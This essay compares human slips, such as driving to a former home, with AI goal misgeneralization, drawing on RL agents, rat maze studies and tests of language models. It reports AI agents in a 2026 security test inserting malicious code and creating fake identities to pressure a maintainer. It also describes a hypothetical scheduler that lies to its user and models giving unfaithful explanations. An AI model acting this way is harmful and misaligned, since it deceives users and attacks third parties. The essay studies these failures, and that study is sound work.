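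The comparison is also harder when the goal changes partway. In one path that Orseau and colleagues tested, the system headed for a magenta balloon and then turned away to a green one. When they assumed a single goal throughout, the device description fit better, with a negative logarithm of 64 against 92 for the agent description (lower is better). When they allowed the goal to change, the agent description fit best, at 30. Langosco and colleagues did not allow for changes of goal in their grid. Someone who sets out for the new house and drifts onto the old route halfway might look like an agent or a device, depending on whether we allow the goal to change.

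*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a different measure, which is roughly how likely it is that a policy's success at a given goal is an accident. The measure compares the policy with models of behaviour at every level of competence, so a clumsy system can still count as pursuing a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

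Even if that is right, the question about the mover is narrower. We only need a situation in which our two explanations predict different turns. Closing a road is one way to create one, and researchers have run similar tests on AI agents and rats.

### Running through the wall

In CoinRun, an end wall that the agent could pass through made it possible to tell whether the agent was heading for the wall or just going right. Training had produced two connected parts in the agent, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor.

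Langosco and colleagues examined the critic's estimates for 950 images from the game. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the end wall was permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times that it got there, even though the critic's estimate in a typical run was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall. Someone who looked only at the critic would have wrongly concluded that the wall was the agent's destination.

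So a system can assign a high value to a place without that place guiding its movements. Likewise, evidence that the mover was still fond of the old house wouldn't show that they drove there because of that fondness.

Going right is a simple rule that works in many situations, so it falls between a destination and a memorized list of moves. The agent could handle levels it had never seen, with obstacles in different places, where a fixed list would fail. A driver could also have a simple rule, such as "stay on the main road until the church".

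### Rats at a crossroads

Psychologists had the same problem with rats in the 1940s. Suppose a rat always starts in the south arm of a plus-shaped maze and finds food in the west arm. It could learn where the food is, or it could learn to turn left. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) explains that the two kinds of learning look the same during training. To distinguish them, researchers start the rat from the north arm. A rat that has learned the place turns right and goes west again, while a rat that has learned the turn goes left into the east arm.

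Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*, gave rats four training runs a day for 14 days and tested them from the opposite arm of the maze on days 8 and 16. On day 8, untreated rats mostly went to the place where the food had been. By day 16, they mostly repeated the turn they had made in training, which took them away from that place.

Three minutes before each test, some rats received an injection of lidocaine, an anaesthetic that temporarily silenced one of two brain areas. Silencing the hippocampus removed the preference for the place on day 8, but on day 16 these rats repeated the turn, as untreated rats did. When part of the caudate nucleus was silenced instead, the rats went to the right place again on day 16. They still knew where the food was, even though untreated rats were by then turning out of habit.

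This is probably the closest animal parallel to the mover, who also knows the right place but drives elsewhere. The parallel isn't exact, because the rats had a new starting point and the food stayed where it was, whereas the mover has a new home and may have the same starting point. But the experiment shows that a brain can store both a destination and a practised turn, and that more practice can shift control from the destination to the turn.

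The timing of the shift can be changed. In *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain*, Mark Packard describes a later experiment in which rats received injections of glutamate, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, after early training sessions. Injections into the hippocampus kept rats going to the place even on day 16, while injections into the caudate made rats repeat the turn as early as day 8.

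Goodman also lists long training, stress and a lack of landmarks as factors that favour learning a turn, while surroundings full of landmarks favour learning a place. Stress seems to push people towards habits in similar tasks too. We can't tell from these findings which kind of learning controls the drive to the old house, because five years of commuting should favour a turning habit, but a town's many landmarks should favour learning the place.

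### Why a failed detour proves less than a successful one

Another classic experiment seemed to show that rats could find their own way to a destination. In 1946, the psychologist Edward Tolman and colleagues taught rats a winding route to food, then blocked it and offered new paths leading in different directions. Of 53 rats, 19 chose the path that led almost directly to where the food had been.

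Later researchers have rarely got this result. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviewed 47 such experiments with rats, monkeys and people, including the original. Subjects chose the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of them. The most common result, in 32%, was a preference for paths next to the original route. *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension* (Wilson and Wilson, 2018) tested people in a virtual version with no distinctive landmark near the goal, and they did not choose the most direct corridor.

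These people presumably had a destination but didn't know which direction it was in. Taking a detour requires both a destination and enough knowledge of the area to reach it by another route, so a failure doesn't show which was missing. Knowledge of the area seems to help. *Solving the detour problem in navigation* describes another early experiment, in which rats that already had experience of a maze quickly found new routes after researchers blocked a path. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* reports that both rodents and people can take excellent detours but don't always manage it.

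Two studies of AI models illustrate the same ambiguity. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each set of directions began with the starting point and destination. A model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. The researchers then sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. A model trained on random wanderings did much better, and 97% of its routes were still valid when the chance was 50%.

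Despite these results, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that the model trained on wanderings was guided by its destination rather than just reciting turns. Inside the model, they found a "goal compass", an internal signal for the direction of the destination from the taxi's current position. When they set the signal to north or south, the taxi went that way. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant destinations.

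The models trained on shortest routes also had a compass that influenced their turns, but they almost never completed a harsh version of the detour test. They were much worse than the other model at representing which intersection they had reached. Beckmann and colleagues could discover this only by intervening inside the models, which is much harder to do with a driver.

A successful detour is therefore good evidence that a destination guides the turns, while a failed detour is weak evidence against it. Failure would be somewhat stronger evidence if the person had moved after five years in the old house, because they probably knew the nearby streets far better than the participants in Wilson and Wilson's study knew their corridors.

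### A closed road during a real slip

Suppose the mover is deep in thought and has already passed the junction where the routes to the two houses split. Roadworks block the road around the next corner. The mover's response could reveal several things.

The driver might get around the roadworks on side streets they had seldom used and park outside the old house. A memorized list of turns couldn't explain that, so the driver must have been steering for the old house at least after the roadworks. The detour wouldn't show whether they had a leftover goal or an outdated belief that home was still there, since either would give them a place to steer for. Nor would it prove that they had been steering for the house before the roadworks. The rats had both kinds of knowledge, and a closed road might make a driver switch from relying on one to relying on the other.

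If the driver only went round the block and rejoined the usual road, the result would be ambiguous. *Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process* describes research finding that people tend to prefer routes that include stretches they have practised, even when a shorter route is available. A better test would close the road where returning to the usual route would take much longer than driving to the old house another way.

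A driver might instead make the next turn from the old route at the first junction of the diversion, even though turning that way there leads away from the house. This would be equivalent to what the rats did on day 16, and good evidence that the driver was following a practised series of turns.

Most drivers would probably notice the mistake, because capture errors depend on a lapse of attention and a barrier across the road is hard to ignore. If a driver then remembered the move and set off for the new house, this would confirm that they knew where they lived, but we would learn little about what had guided the earlier turns.

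Changing where the trip starts, as the researchers did with the rats, would be less likely than a barrier to remind drivers that they have moved. If someone who has moved sets out from a dentist on the far side of town and still ends up at their old house by roads they have rarely driven, a memorized series of turns is a poor explanation. People who keep diaries of their slips could record where each trip began and how often they had driven that route before.

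The familiar examples differ in how well a memorized series of turns explains them. Amaya's driver was returning from dropping off a rental truck, which was probably not a practised trip. Unless the routes to both houses began on the same roads, something other than a memorized list must have got the driver as far as the familiar streets. William James began his walk in the street where his old school had been, so a series of turns he had learned as a boy would explain his route as well as a destination would.

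## Whose goal is missed: the driver's intention and the designer's objective

The drive in case A ended at the old house instead of the new one, whatever guided the turns. That seems to satisfy the fourth requirement, which is only that the behaviour miss the intended goal. But the mover missed their own goal, while the CoinRun agent missed its designers' goal, which it may never have represented.

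Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives for an AI system: what its designers want, the scoring they use in training to try to express it, and the objective that best describes what the system then does. In goal misgeneralization, the system's behaviour departs from the objective expressed by the scoring. A driver's intention is hard to place in this scheme because it sets the standard for success, as the designers' wishes do, but is also supposed to guide the driving.

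### The shopping list

*Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* (Frost, 2012) discusses a story from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list says butter and he comes home with margarine, he should change what he bought, and it would be absurd to correct the list. But if the detective has written "butter", the detective's record should change. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit", according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

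Anscombe assumes that the list and the shopping disagree, that nothing else has gone wrong, and that we can locate a mistake by asking what ought to change. It follows that the shopper has made a mistake in performance, while the detective has made one in judgment. The driver's error looks like the shopper's, because the plan to go to the new house was fine and the driver should have turned the other way.

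Anscombe adds that it makes no difference whether the shopper wrote the list himself or his wife gave it to him. His own list expresses an intention and hers is an order, but he can fail to follow either in the same way. A designer's objective is like the wife's list, and the mover's intention is like the shopper's own. If Anscombe is right, the fourth requirement doesn't depend on who set the goal.

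The CoinRun agent, however, was never given a list and learned only from its points. Gopher, the language model that output "What's 6?", is closer to the shopper because its prompt included, besides the ten examples, an instruction to give the value of the expression once all the variables were known. So an AI system can miss the intended goal even when that goal is written in its prompt.

The main objection to Anscombe is that mistakes in performance may really be mistakes in judgment. The philosopher Lloyd Humberstone thinks they all come from false beliefs, and the shopper may well have mistaken the margarine for butter. Anscombe's counterexample is someone who says "Now I press Button A" while pressing Button B. Frost adds that a person who stubs a thumb on the side of the machine needn't have a false belief about where the button is. This is convincing for clumsy mistakes, but the mover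 drove skilfully, so we need a separate argument that someone can do that and still end up at the wrong house without a false belief.

Frost also raises a question of timing. A shopper who is halfway round the store hasn't failed to buy butter yet, but they can't come home without it and claim they haven't finished. It is unclear whether a mover who turns round after two streets and gets home slightly late has missed their goal. Researchers avoid this problem because their test episodes have a fixed end. For a drive, a reasonable choice is to score the result when the driver parks.

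### Intention without the matching belief

Amaya argues in *Out of Habit* that the mover's drive doesn't need a false belief. The target is a common view in philosophy that when people act on an intention, their beliefs about how to achieve it guide what they do. The argument has three premises:

1. The driver is acting on an intention to get home.
2. The driver believes that getting home means going to the new house.
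3. The route the driver takes goes against that belief.

If all three are true, something other than belief must connect the intention to the route. Amaya thinks it is habit, which works like a default. Intending to go home is enough to start the usual route, and the driver follows it unless a reason to do otherwise comes to mind in time. Other beliefs, such as the belief that a red light means stop, can still guide parts of the drive.

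One could deny the first premise, because an intention can cause behaviour without the person acting on it. In Donald Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. Amaya, in *The Argument from Slips*, replies that slips are much more closely related to what the person intended. The mover drove to their own old place, not to an uncle's house or to a friend who lives next door. If they had intended something quite different, they would probably have driven somewhere else.

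The mover's intention still had an effect during the drive, and it helped to produce the wrong drive. In CoinRun, by contrast, the designers' wishes had no further effect on the agent after training. If they had then decided that they wanted it to avoid coins, it would still have run to the end of the level.

The second premise is more vulnerable, because the driver may have briefly believed that they still lived at the old house. Amaya answers that beliefs combine with one another and affect many kinds of behaviour, so someone who believed this should also give the old address to a friend who phones during the drive. Slips tend to be isolated, and they nearly always replace the right action with a more practised one. On this view, slips shouldn't produce new behaviour, so it would be a problem for Amaya if a driver found an unfamiliar way round roadworks to the old house.

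Amaya accepts that some beliefs are too short-lived to combine with others. This concession matters because experiments under time pressure suggest that outdated expectations can come to mind for a fraction of a second. Amaya's argument is therefore strong against a false belief that lasts for the whole drive, but much weaker against one that appears only at the junction.

### What the driver would say while turning

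Kalis and Ometto (2019), in *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action*, argue instead that much habitual behaviour is done for reasons. They start from Anscombe's idea that people who act intentionally can say what they are doing and why, without having to watch themselves to find out. They add that people can have this knowledge without deliberating beforehand or keeping it at the front of their minds, and that they often have it when they act out of habit.

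Their example is a runner who reaches for her running shoes at nine every morning and may do so even on the day after injuring her knee. If asked why, she can answer that she is going for a run. She is therefore acting for a reason, although she has forgotten a much better reason to stay at home. A mover turning left could likewise answer, "I'm driving home."

Amaya attacks this kind of view with the example of the mover, whose steps don't match the reasons they would give. The driver walks to the car, leaves the car park and takes the freeway south, all in order to get home. But if asked how to get home, they would have described a different route. If asked why they were going south when the new house is in the north, they would probably have given a blank stare.

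This is a serious problem for Kalis and Ometto, who say that their view leaves no room for people to be mistaken about how the steps of their own actions serve their ends. They could reply as they do about the runner, who isn't surprised to find that she is reaching for her shoes but is surprised to remember that she is injured. Similarly, the mover isn't surprised to be on this road but is surprised to remember the move. The cases differ, though, because putting on running shoes is a step towards running, even for someone who shouldn't run, while turning left isn't a step towards the new house.

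Kalis and Ometto also allow that some habits are unintentional because the person has no such knowledge of them. They could count the left turn among these habits, but that would be odd if the driver can immediately say that they are turning left to get home.

### Which intention the drive goes against

Mylopoulos argues that a slip has to go against a proximal intention, which guides what the person is doing now. A distal intention concerns the future, such as a decision at breakfast to go to the new house this evening. Someone who meant to take out the rubbish after dinner but settles on the couch with a book has gone against a distal intention, and may simply have changed their mind.

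Even failing to act on a proximal intention isn't enough for a slip. A pedestrian who is lost in thought when the light turns green fails to act on a proximal intention to cross, but hasn't slipped, because slipping means carrying out an intention in the wrong way. Mylopoulos explains slips by saying that the intention points to a stored routine, which attention has to keep active. If attention lapses, a similar routine can take over. On this account, Amaya's talk of dispositions leaves out the mental representations that produce them.

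Part of the evidence comes from a 1999 study by Manly and colleagues, which used the same kind of digit task as Datta and colleagues. People who reported many everyday slips performed differently on the task from people who reported few. This difference disappeared when the researchers changed the task to demand less sustained attention, even though people still had to withhold their response to one of the digits. Mylopoulos takes this to suggest that everyday slips have more to do with losing track of the task than with being unable to stop a habit.

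The difficulty for this account is identifying the mover's proximal intention. If it is "drive to the new house", the drive clearly goes against it. If it is only "drive home", it may refer to the old routine, which the mover then follows correctly. If the mover forms a new intention at each junction, such as "turn left here", they carry out each one perfectly.

For the fourth requirement, we can compare the driver's intended destination with where the driver ended up. The old house is no longer home, so a driver who parks there has failed to drive home, even if the intention didn't include an address. The wording of the intention matters more for explaining the error, because it affects whether the fault arose when the driver formed the proximal intention or afterwards.

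### How people catch their own slips

People often catch a slip after starting it, so Norman infers that they must have a way of monitoring their behaviour that is separate from whatever selects and carries out the action. A monitor can compare an intention with an action only when both are described at the same level, so Norman proposes that people have many monitors. In speech, one might check pronunciation, another word choice, and another meaning.

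The time people take to notice a slip varies a great deal. One person in Norman's collection stopped just before pouring tea into an empty tomato can beside the teacup. Another poured orange juice into a coffee mug, drank it, and noticed only when she wanted coffee and saw the remains of the juice. Similarly, a driver may not notice a slip until seeing someone else's car in the driveway.

Once the driver notices the mistake, we can expect them to disown the drive, because they still intend to go home and it was wrong by their own standard. They can set off for the new house at once because they know the way. We can also expect them not to defend the old house as a destination, because they had no reason to prefer it.

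According to Amaya, people who slip usually recognize the mistake without effort once someone points it out, and they don't try to justify it. People who cling to a false belief, by contrast, often reinterpret their behaviour to fit that belief.

But disowning an action is weaker evidence of a slip when the person has something to gain from calling it one. The officer who shot Oscar Grant put his hands to his head immediately afterwards and exclaimed in disbelief. That reaction is better evidence of a slip than anything he said at his trial, when he had a reason to deny that he meant to shoot.

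### The scheduler that argues

Shah and colleagues' hypothetical restaurant-booking scheduler behaves very differently when someone corrects it. When Alice asks for a video call, it replies that she has been missing the curry at a Thai restaurant and would enjoy going. When she says she would rather not get sick, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch Covid, and she agrees to go.

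The mover knows their new address and is trying to get there, so reminding them of it corrects the drive. The scheduler also has correct information about what Alice wants, but it treats her preference only as an obstacle to its plan, so a reminder just leads it to try another argument.

Systems with misgeneralized goals do not always resist correction. The scheduler is hypothetical, and the CoinRun agent had no way to argue. Gopher asked its unnecessary question and then gave the right answer. The agent that followed its partner round the coloured spheres could observe its penalties but kept following. In Norman's terms, it had feedback but no working comparison between that feedback and the intended goal.

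Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't require a system to defend its goal, so the mover's willingness to turn round doesn't rule out goal misgeneralization. But it is strong evidence against the idea that reaching the old house was the whole person's goal in the way that booking restaurants is the scheduler's goal.

### Slips that nobody notices and results that people keep

People never notice some of their slips. Suppose the mover takes the old turning while daydreaming, a diversion sends them back to the right road, and they arrive at the new house without realizing their mistake. This slip doesn't meet the fourth requirement, because they still achieved their goal. If they had instead parked outside the old house and fallen asleep in the car, they would have missed their goal without disowning anything. We could say only that they would disown the drive if they noticed the slip.

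Even when other people notice the error, correcting it may take a while. Norman describes a driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror but said "window", and kept repeating the request while the passenger tried to work out what to do to the window. Another person told a story about a water skier who was almost hit by "another car". When a listener pointed out the error, the speaker was sceptical until a second listener confirmed it. This was still quite unlike the scheduler's behaviour, because the speaker doubted having said "car" but didn't argue that there had been a car on the water.

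People may also accept the result of a slip. One of Norman's informants went to buy cigarettes from a vending machine but absent-mindedly put the money in the coffee machine next to it. The money wouldn't come back, so the informant took the coffee without really wanting it, then went to get more change for the cigarettes. Someone who has moved house and arrives at the old one by mistake might similarly run into a former neighbour and decide to stay for dinner.

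The drive was still a slip even though the driver decided to stay, because they made that decision after arriving. If they had decided at the junction to see the neighbour, there would have been no slip. Similarly, designers might decide after a test that an agent that runs to the end of the level is useful, but the agent would still have missed the goal they tested it against.

A driver who stands outside the old house and says, "I suppose I wanted to come back," is a harder case. Sigmund Freud treated slips as evidence of hidden motives. While discussing a speaker's work at a conference, Norman said "reputation" when he meant "representation". He admits that it is easy to explain this slip by his concern about the speaker's reputation. But the two words also sound alike and are the same part of speech, and he thinks most slips have several causes. Nostalgia for the old house could make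 a driver more likely to slip without being the reason for the drive. The driver may also have thought of this explanation only after arriving.

### Treating the driver as the designer of the habit

So far, the same person has set the goal and missed it. We could instead treat the driver as the designer and the habit as the system they trained. The driver wanted a routine that would get them home, and is now as unhappy with it as the designers of the CoinRun agent might be when it runs past the coin.

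This removes much of the contrast with AI. The driver notices the mistake and disowns it, but that alone doesn't change the routine, so the driver may make the same mistake again. Amaya points out that learning that a routine is inappropriate doesn't get rid of the disposition to follow it.

One objection is that few people design their habits. They drive home because they want to get home, and the habit forms as a side effect. But institutions do train people deliberately, and they can get the training wrong. The police in Amaya's example warned officers about confusing their guns with their tasers, but officers couldn't bring their guns to the ten hours of taser training, so they never practised drawing the taser while wearing both. They also received one of two holster layouts at random at the start of each shift, which made it hard to form a reliable new routine.

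Another objection is that a habit isn't a separate system with its own goal. Amaya argues that the intention to go home starts the routine, so the routine serves the driver even when it takes them to the wrong place. That is true, but people also start AI systems for their own purposes, and those systems can still pursue the wrong goal.

The bigger problem is that the routine isn't capable of reaching the new house without retraining. So even if we call the driver its designer, the failure isn't goal misgeneralization under the stricter definition.

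A case that Kalis and Ometto discuss avoids this problem. A group of Soviet soldiers landed in Cuba on a secret mission and unthinkingly marched away in perfect formation, as good soldiers had to at their home base, which gave them away. If we treat the army as the designer, the system it trained was the whole soldier, who could easily have walked out of formation. If we also describe the army's goal broadly, as having soldiers do what each posting requires, the march meets all four requirements. But each soldier presumably wanted to stay hidden too, so the march was also a slip by the soldiers' own intentions.

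## What the comparison gets right and wrong about AI failures

Language models receive instructions in words, so their errors can resemble the mover's more closely than those of the agents in CoinRun and the maze, which learned only from points. A model can have the right goal in its prompt and the skill to reach it, yet still produce a more familiar response. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to provoke such errors.

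### Familiar answers to altered questions

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) created 164 test items by altering well-known maths problems and logic puzzles so that the usual solution no longer worked. One was based on the puzzle behind the Fibonacci sequence, in which a pair of rabbits keeps breeding. In the altered version, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model (a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers) reinterpreted them as temporarily infertile and calculated the usual growing population. Another prompt included a statement that the puzzle was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, which a model treated as a typo.

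A wrong answer might only mean that the model had misread the question. To check this, Jang and colleagues had another model judge whether the opening paragraphs of each solution took the altered condition into account, and then scored only the solutions that did. On the puzzles, switching on Qwen3-32B's long reasoning raised the share of solutions that took the condition into account from 84% to 96%. But only 38% of those solutions reached the right answer, compared with 74% when the reasoning was off. The gap was smaller for other models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 70% either way.

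This looks a lot like the error of someone who has just moved, mentions the new address on leaving the office, and then takes the turn toward the old one. But not all of these errors are slips. A model that dismisses a condition as a typo has misread the task and acted on that reading, which Norman would call a mistake. It is an understandable mistake, since users do make typos.

Reminders helped the models less than they would help the mover. Jang and colleagues tested three versions of a hint on altered competition problems, each saying that the question contained no typos and that the model had to follow the instructions. Among solutions in which the model registered the altered condition, the share with the right answer rose from 33% to between 38% and 45%. The share was 75% on the original problems.

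*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design for medical diagnosis, with 5,383 pairs of patient stories. The altered story in each pair keeps most of the original but swaps the symptoms that distinguish two similar diseases, which changes the correct diagnosis. A model falls into the trap if it diagnoses the original patient correctly and then gives the altered patient the same diagnosis. In over 35% of GPT-5's errors, the model ignored the new symptoms completely. In the rest, it mentioned them but analysed them too little or explained them away. Ignoring a symptom is more like missing a road sign than like a capture error, because someone who drives to their old home out of habit knows all along that they have moved.

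The medical test also leaves open whether the model failed for lack of capability. A correct diagnosis of the original patient shows that the model can recognize that patient's disease, but the altered patient has a different one. Before ruling out a capability failure, we would want to see the model diagnose an ordinary case of the second disease.

### A warning compared with a formula

Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the passenger's reminder in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*. They collected 72 cases from atmospheric and environmental science in which a familiar formula works only under certain conditions. For a small rise in carbon dioxide, for example, the extra heating is roughly proportional to the rise. Applying that rule to a doubling from 280 parts per million gives 5.35 watts per square metre, while the correct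 logarithmic formula gives 3.71.

When a change in one condition made the familiar formula invalid, accuracy fell by 13 to 57 percentage points across 16 open-model set-ups. Depending on the set-up, 32% to 69% of the wrong answers were within 2% of the value the familiar formula gives.

Ran and colleagues then added one sentence to the problem. When the sentence warned that the standard formula did not hold, like a passenger saying "we don't live there any more", it recovered only 0.7 to 8.4 points. When it supplied the correct formula, which is more like giving directions, it closed most of the gap. In a separate test on 17 of the cases, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash got 23% right unaided, 54% with a handbook of 60 formulas that included the right one, and 97% with the right formula alone.

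By the reminder test, these models resemble the lost driver in case D more than the mover, because a warning that the old route is wrong is little use to a driver who knows no other. But Ran and colleagues point out that a model may contain the formula and fail to retrieve it while solving the problem, which is probably what happened with the strongest models. Without being given the formulas, GPT-5.5 scored 78% on 46 related problems with extended reasoning off, while frontier models scored 97% to 99% with it on. Similarly, people who had practised a key press for four days returned to it mainly when they had little time to respond.

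Extended reasoning doesn't always help. It made Qwen3-32B worse on the altered puzzles, though that was an older model and the tasks were different. A longer chain of reasoning gives a model more chances both to retrieve the right method and to revert to the familiar one.

Ran and colleagues also tested a simple form of self-correction by asking DeepSeek V4 Flash, alongside each problem, whether the standard formula applied. It answered "no" for 32% of the problems where the formula failed and 6% of those where it worked, so its judgements were somewhat informative. But these judgements made no visible difference to its errors. When it got a problem wrong, its answer matched the standard formula 53% of the time after it had said "no" and 52% of the time after it had said the formula applied. Giving models such judgements before they solved the problem changed overall accuracy by less than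 one point.

### Right reasoning followed by the wrong action

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave language models a set of buttons that paid out different random amounts. To do well, a player has to try unfamiliar buttons as well as press the best one found so far. The researchers asked Gemma2 27B, a mid-sized Google model, to follow a standard algorithm that scores each button by its average payout plus a bonus for rarely tried buttons, and then to press the button with the highest score. The model identified the right button in 87% of its written calculations. In those cases, it still pressed the best button it had already tried 58% of the time, and the right one 21% of the time.

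The model wrote the right answer just before taking the wrong action, which makes this one of the closest parallels to case A. The main difference is the error rate. A driver who worked out the way to the new house every evening but usually drove to the old one would seem to lack some capability. The wrong presses also weren't clearly a practised routine. Schmied and colleagues found something more like one in Gemma2 2B, a much smaller model. When the record of past presses repeated one button, this model chose that button up to 96% of the time, even if its reward was low. For Gemma2 27B, the figure was 14%.

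A model's written reasoning also might not control what it does next. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe an experiment in which the correct answer to every earlier question was "A". Models picked up this pattern and gave wrong answers because of it, but they wrote plausible reasons that never mentioned it. If Gemma's calculation did not influence its button presses, comparing the calculation to an intention that a habit overrides would be misleading.

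Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured the gap between what models can do and what they do. They define goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the system's average score, R₀ is the score from acting at random, and R* is the score it would get by using its capabilities fully. They estimated R* by testing the parts of each task separately.

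In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with random errors of about 10%. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step towards building something than when it was the whole task. In a longer task, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Adding "really go for it" to the prompt improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's towers, but they still fell well short of what its measuring skill allowed.

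We can apply the formula to the invented driver who gets home on 80% of evenings without a reminder and 99% with one. If random turning led home 1% of the time, this driver would score (80 − 1) / (99 − 1), or about 0.81. The lost driver, who gets home on 10% of evenings with or without a reminder, would score 1 because this driver has no unused capability. The measure is therefore good at identifying capability failures.

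However, this measure doesn't distinguish a slip from a wrong goal. The CoinRun agent would also score badly, because it has skills that it doesn't use to get the coin. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they tested models only against the goal in the prompt. They suggest that developers may have trained some models to keep their outputs short, which would conflict with careful measuring. A model that measures each block once could have the prompt's goal and fail to act on it, or it could be succeeding at keeping its output short.

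### If a model calls its own attack harmful

The same ambiguity arises in a more serious case. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran cybersecurity tests in which AI agents had live internet access. The models were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Dunton (2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving the code. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's count of 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts at two challenges, with no known harm.

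Asking such a model about the attack separately afterwards would not settle what kind of failure this was, even if it answered that attacking would be harmful.

We would expect that answer from a slip, since the mover would also give the right address if asked. But it is also compatible with a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues' imagined scheduler knows that Alice would prefer a video call and books a restaurant anyway. A model could correctly classify an attack as harmful and still pursue some other goal, such as completing the challenge.

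An AI failure may also come from a false belief about the situation. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes four incidents in which Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. An agent that believes its target is imaginary may still object to attacking real people.

If the agent attacked just as often after being reminded during the test that its target was a real person, that would be evidence against a simple slip. It wouldn't be conclusive, because a model that treated the whole scenario as fictional could treat the reminder as part of the fiction. A better test would ask the model to assess the attack immediately before it chose what to do, and compare the attack rate with runs that left the question out. A sharp drop would suggest that the model could already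 judge the attack correctly but hadn't been applying that judgement. If the rate stayed the same, we would still have to find out whether the cause was a wrong goal or a false belief.

Examining the model's internal activity might help with that. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes probes that use this activity to try to infer what an agent believes about its surroundings and what moves it is planning. Researchers can then check whether the agent's actions make sense given those beliefs. In a cybersecurity test, similar probes might show whether the agent represented its target as real while attacking it.

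### One hundred drives home

We could also classify failures by how consistent they are, without asking what the system knows. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times and split their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is consistent error, such as always choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is inconsistency between attempts. Hägele and colleagues associate bias with the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, and compare failures dominated by variance to industrial accidents. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions.

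Capture errors don't fit neatly as either bias or variance. Suppose the mover drives home 100 times, reaching the new house 93 times and the old house 7 times. In the simplest version of the calculation, bias depends only on the most common outcome, which is the new house, so the bias is 0 and the variance is 0.07. All the error counts as inconsistency, although every wrong drive ended at the same address.

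A more sensitive version, based on the Brier score, compares the average outcome with the right one. The right outcome is 1 for the new house and 0 for the old, and the average over the 100 drives is 0.93 and 0.07. This gives

bias² = (1 − 0.93)² + (0 − 0.07)² = 0.0098

variance = (0.93 × 0.07) + (0.07 × 0.93) = 0.1302

The table compares this driver with two others:

| 100 drives | Bias² | Variance | Share of error from variance |
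|---|---|---|---|
| 93 to the new house, 7 to the old house | 0.0098 | 0.1302 | 93% |
| 93 to the new house, 7 to seven different places | 0.0056 | 0.1344 | 96% |
| 100 to the old house | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The calculation easily identifies the driver who always goes to the old house, but it barely distinguishes the mover from someone who gets lost in a different way each time, because the result mostly reflects that errors are rare. To see the habit, we have to look only at the errors and count how many ended at the same place. All seven of the mover's errors did. Ran and colleagues made a similar calculation when they counted how many wrong answers matched the familiar formula.

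The result also depends on which drives we group together. Suppose all seven errors happened on the ten evenings when the driver was on a phone call. On those evenings the old house was the most common destination, so in the simplest version the bias is 1. On the other 90 evenings the driver made no errors. A failure that seems rare and random can therefore be a consistent one whose trigger we haven't identified, in an AI model as well as a driver.

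An experiment by Hägele and colleagues suggests that AI can make errors something like slips. They trained models of different sizes to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. They add that bias could come to dominate if designers reward the wrong thing.

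### Reminders, varied training and more capability

A reminder works if the system has the right goal and the skill to pursue it, but a more familiar response has taken over. This is why one remark from a passenger is enough for the driver who has moved. A reminder can't supply a missing formula, and the CoinRun agent has no way to receive a reminder. The reminder also has to come shortly before the choice, so telling the driver about the move at breakfast doesn't help, because the driver remembers it then.

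If nobody is there to give a reminder, a system could make several attempts and take the most common result. Suppose a navigation system picks the old address 7% of the time, independently on each attempt. The majority of three attempts would be wrong only about 1.4% of the time. But if something about tonight's trip raises the error rate to 70%, the majority would be wrong about 78% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to the same question and found that this reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged. They also note that averaging is impractical for many real-world actions, because a system can't undo them and try again.

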